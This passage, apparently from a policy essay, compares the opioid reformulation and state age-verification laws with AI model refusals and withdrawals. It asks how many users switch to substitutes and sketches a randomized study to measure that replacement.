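The share of people who switched could have been much lower, because heroin may be more dangerous per user. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a pill and 10 die each year. If a new formula leads 500 to quit and 500 to switch to a drug that is twice as deadly, 10 people still die each year, even though misuse has halved. The study also measures short-term effects on people who were mostly already misusing opioids. A pill that is hard to crush may stop others from starting, but that benefit would take years to appear in death rates.

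### Age checks on adult websites

In January 2023, Louisiana began requiring websites with substantial adult content to verify visitors' ages, and 17 more states passed similar laws over the next two years. Some sites complied and others ignored the laws. Pornhub, the most popular site of this kind, blocked visitors from Florida in protest when the state's law took effect, according to the digital rights group EFF.

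*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on Google searches. It used a synthetic control, a relative of difference-in-differences that compares the affected state with a weighted average of several unaffected states, chosen to match its earlier history. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the largest complying site were 51% lower than expected, and searches for the largest non-complying site were 48.1% higher.

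Each percentage is a share of a different starting number, so the two don't show that the second site replaced nearly all the lost searches. If both sites began with 100 searches, the first lost 51 and the second gained 48, replacing 94% of the loss. If the second site began with only 40, it gained 19 and replaced 38%. Google publishes relative rather than absolute numbers, and the two percentages alone aren't enough to calculate the replaced share.

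The study also can't show how far total use fell. It measures searches rather than visits, and someone who uses a VPN to appear to be in another state may disappear from the first state's figures while still visiting the same site. A related analysis by George Ford for the Phoenix Center (2025) found that searches for VPNs stayed elevated for about 20 weeks, while searches for "free porn" rose and showed no sign of falling back. Sites that ignore age laws may have weaker rules about other harmful material, so some visitors may have moved to a worse substitute, but search data can't show whether they did.

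### How far the results apply to AI

The three markets differ from AI in ways that affect how many users find a substitute.

| | CVS | OxyContin | Adult websites | AI models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's position | About 3% of cigarettes bought by the panel | One opioid brand among many | The most popular site | Anything from a small share to a temporary lead |
| Distance to the next supplier | Another shop | An illegal market, closer in some states | Another website | Another app, a new contract or a powerful computer |
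| Habit | Dependence on nicotine rather than on the shop | Dependence on opioids | Weak attachment to one site | Saved conversations and software built around one model |
| Legal risk of switching | None for adults | Arrest | Little, because the laws bind the sites | Usually none, though the intended use may be a crime |

The difference between CVS's two groups of customers probably carries over to AI. People who already bought cigarettes elsewhere had nothing to learn or arrange when CVS stopped selling them. One developer's refusal should likewise matter less to a company with accounts at two AI developers. Heroin deaths rose most where heroin was already common, and the direction of that result probably carries over too, though the size of the effect may not. A developer's refusal should have less effect on users who already know how to run an open-weight model.

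The replacement rates are a poor guide to what AI users would do. People dependent on nicotine or opioids are driven to keep looking for a supplier, while someone whose chatbot declines a question may forget about it. But opening a second chatbot takes less effort than finding a heroin dealer. The adult websites are the best comparison for ordinary questions, because an alternative is just as easy to reach and the user runs little legal risk. None of the three cases closely resembles the situation of a company that has built its software around one model. The Defense Department's months of work to replace Claude are a better guide for such companies.

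The OxyContin result applies to AI only if the substitute is more dangerous than the original. Heroin was cheap and easy to get, and it gave users what the reformulated pill no longer did. An uncensored model on a private computer runs unmonitored, but it is usually less capable than the closed model that refused the request.

Most importantly, customers in each of these markets could get an identical or close substitute from the first day, so the cases provide little evidence about what happens when a pivotal supplier withdraws. The substitutes also changed slowly, whereas the replacement rate for an AI model would probably rise as rivals' models improved.

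### A comparable study for AI

Researchers could adapt the design of a recent experiment. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and paid them $40 a week to stop using AI. It randomly assigned them to stop for one day or two weeks. Because participants gave up all AI services, the experiment can't show which service they would have switched to.

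A study of substitution would remove only one developer's service. With participants' consent, software on their computers and phones would first record their use of every AI service for eight weeks to show who already uses a second one. Researchers would then randomly divide participants into three groups. The first would keep every service, the second would lose the developer's service, and the software would block one type of request for the third. That type should be harmless, such as debugging code, because researchers cannot help participants complete dangerous tasks.

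The main result would be the replaced share, calculated as in the two-region example. Suppose people who lose the service make 20 fewer requests a week to it than the control group and 12 more to other services. Other suppliers would then have replaced 60% of the requests. If independent reviewers find that the substitutes complete the work only 80% as often as the original service, the replaced share of finished work is 48%.

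With about 290 people per group, an experiment would have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in the share who open another service. If only one participant in 20 works in security, detecting the same rise among security workers would require about 5,800 people per group, so researchers should recruit those workers separately. They should also vary the length of the block. Comparing people who lose the service for two weeks with people who lose it for three months would show how much a short experiment understates switching.

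Volunteers who accept $40 a week may depend on AI less than other users do, so the researchers should also study real withdrawals. The best opportunity would be a model that a developer releases in some countries months before others. The researchers could compare weekly use of all suppliers in the two groups of countries, check that earlier trends were parallel, and run a placebo test on an earlier date. Mummalaneni and Zhang describe how to estimate diversion ratios without tracking individual customers after a shop removes a product, which could help where privacy rules prevent researchers from linking records. If a new restriction takes effect in every country at once, researchers could follow the OxyContin study and compare groups by how much they had relied on what the developer removed.

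No panel will recruit many people who intend serious harm, so researchers would need indirect measures for them, such as downloads of modified models in affected and unaffected countries. Like Italian searches for VPNs, these would show attempts to find a substitute but not whether people found one, so the study would also need data on attacks.

Researchers should set up the panel and the analysis plan before the next withdrawal, because a model can disappear with a few hours' notice. Lang and colleagues registered their plan in advance. Researchers who choose the comparison countries, the time window and the definition of an inexperienced user afterwards can much more easily reach the answer they expect. The studies of Italy's block show that such choices may even change whether the effect is a gain or a loss.
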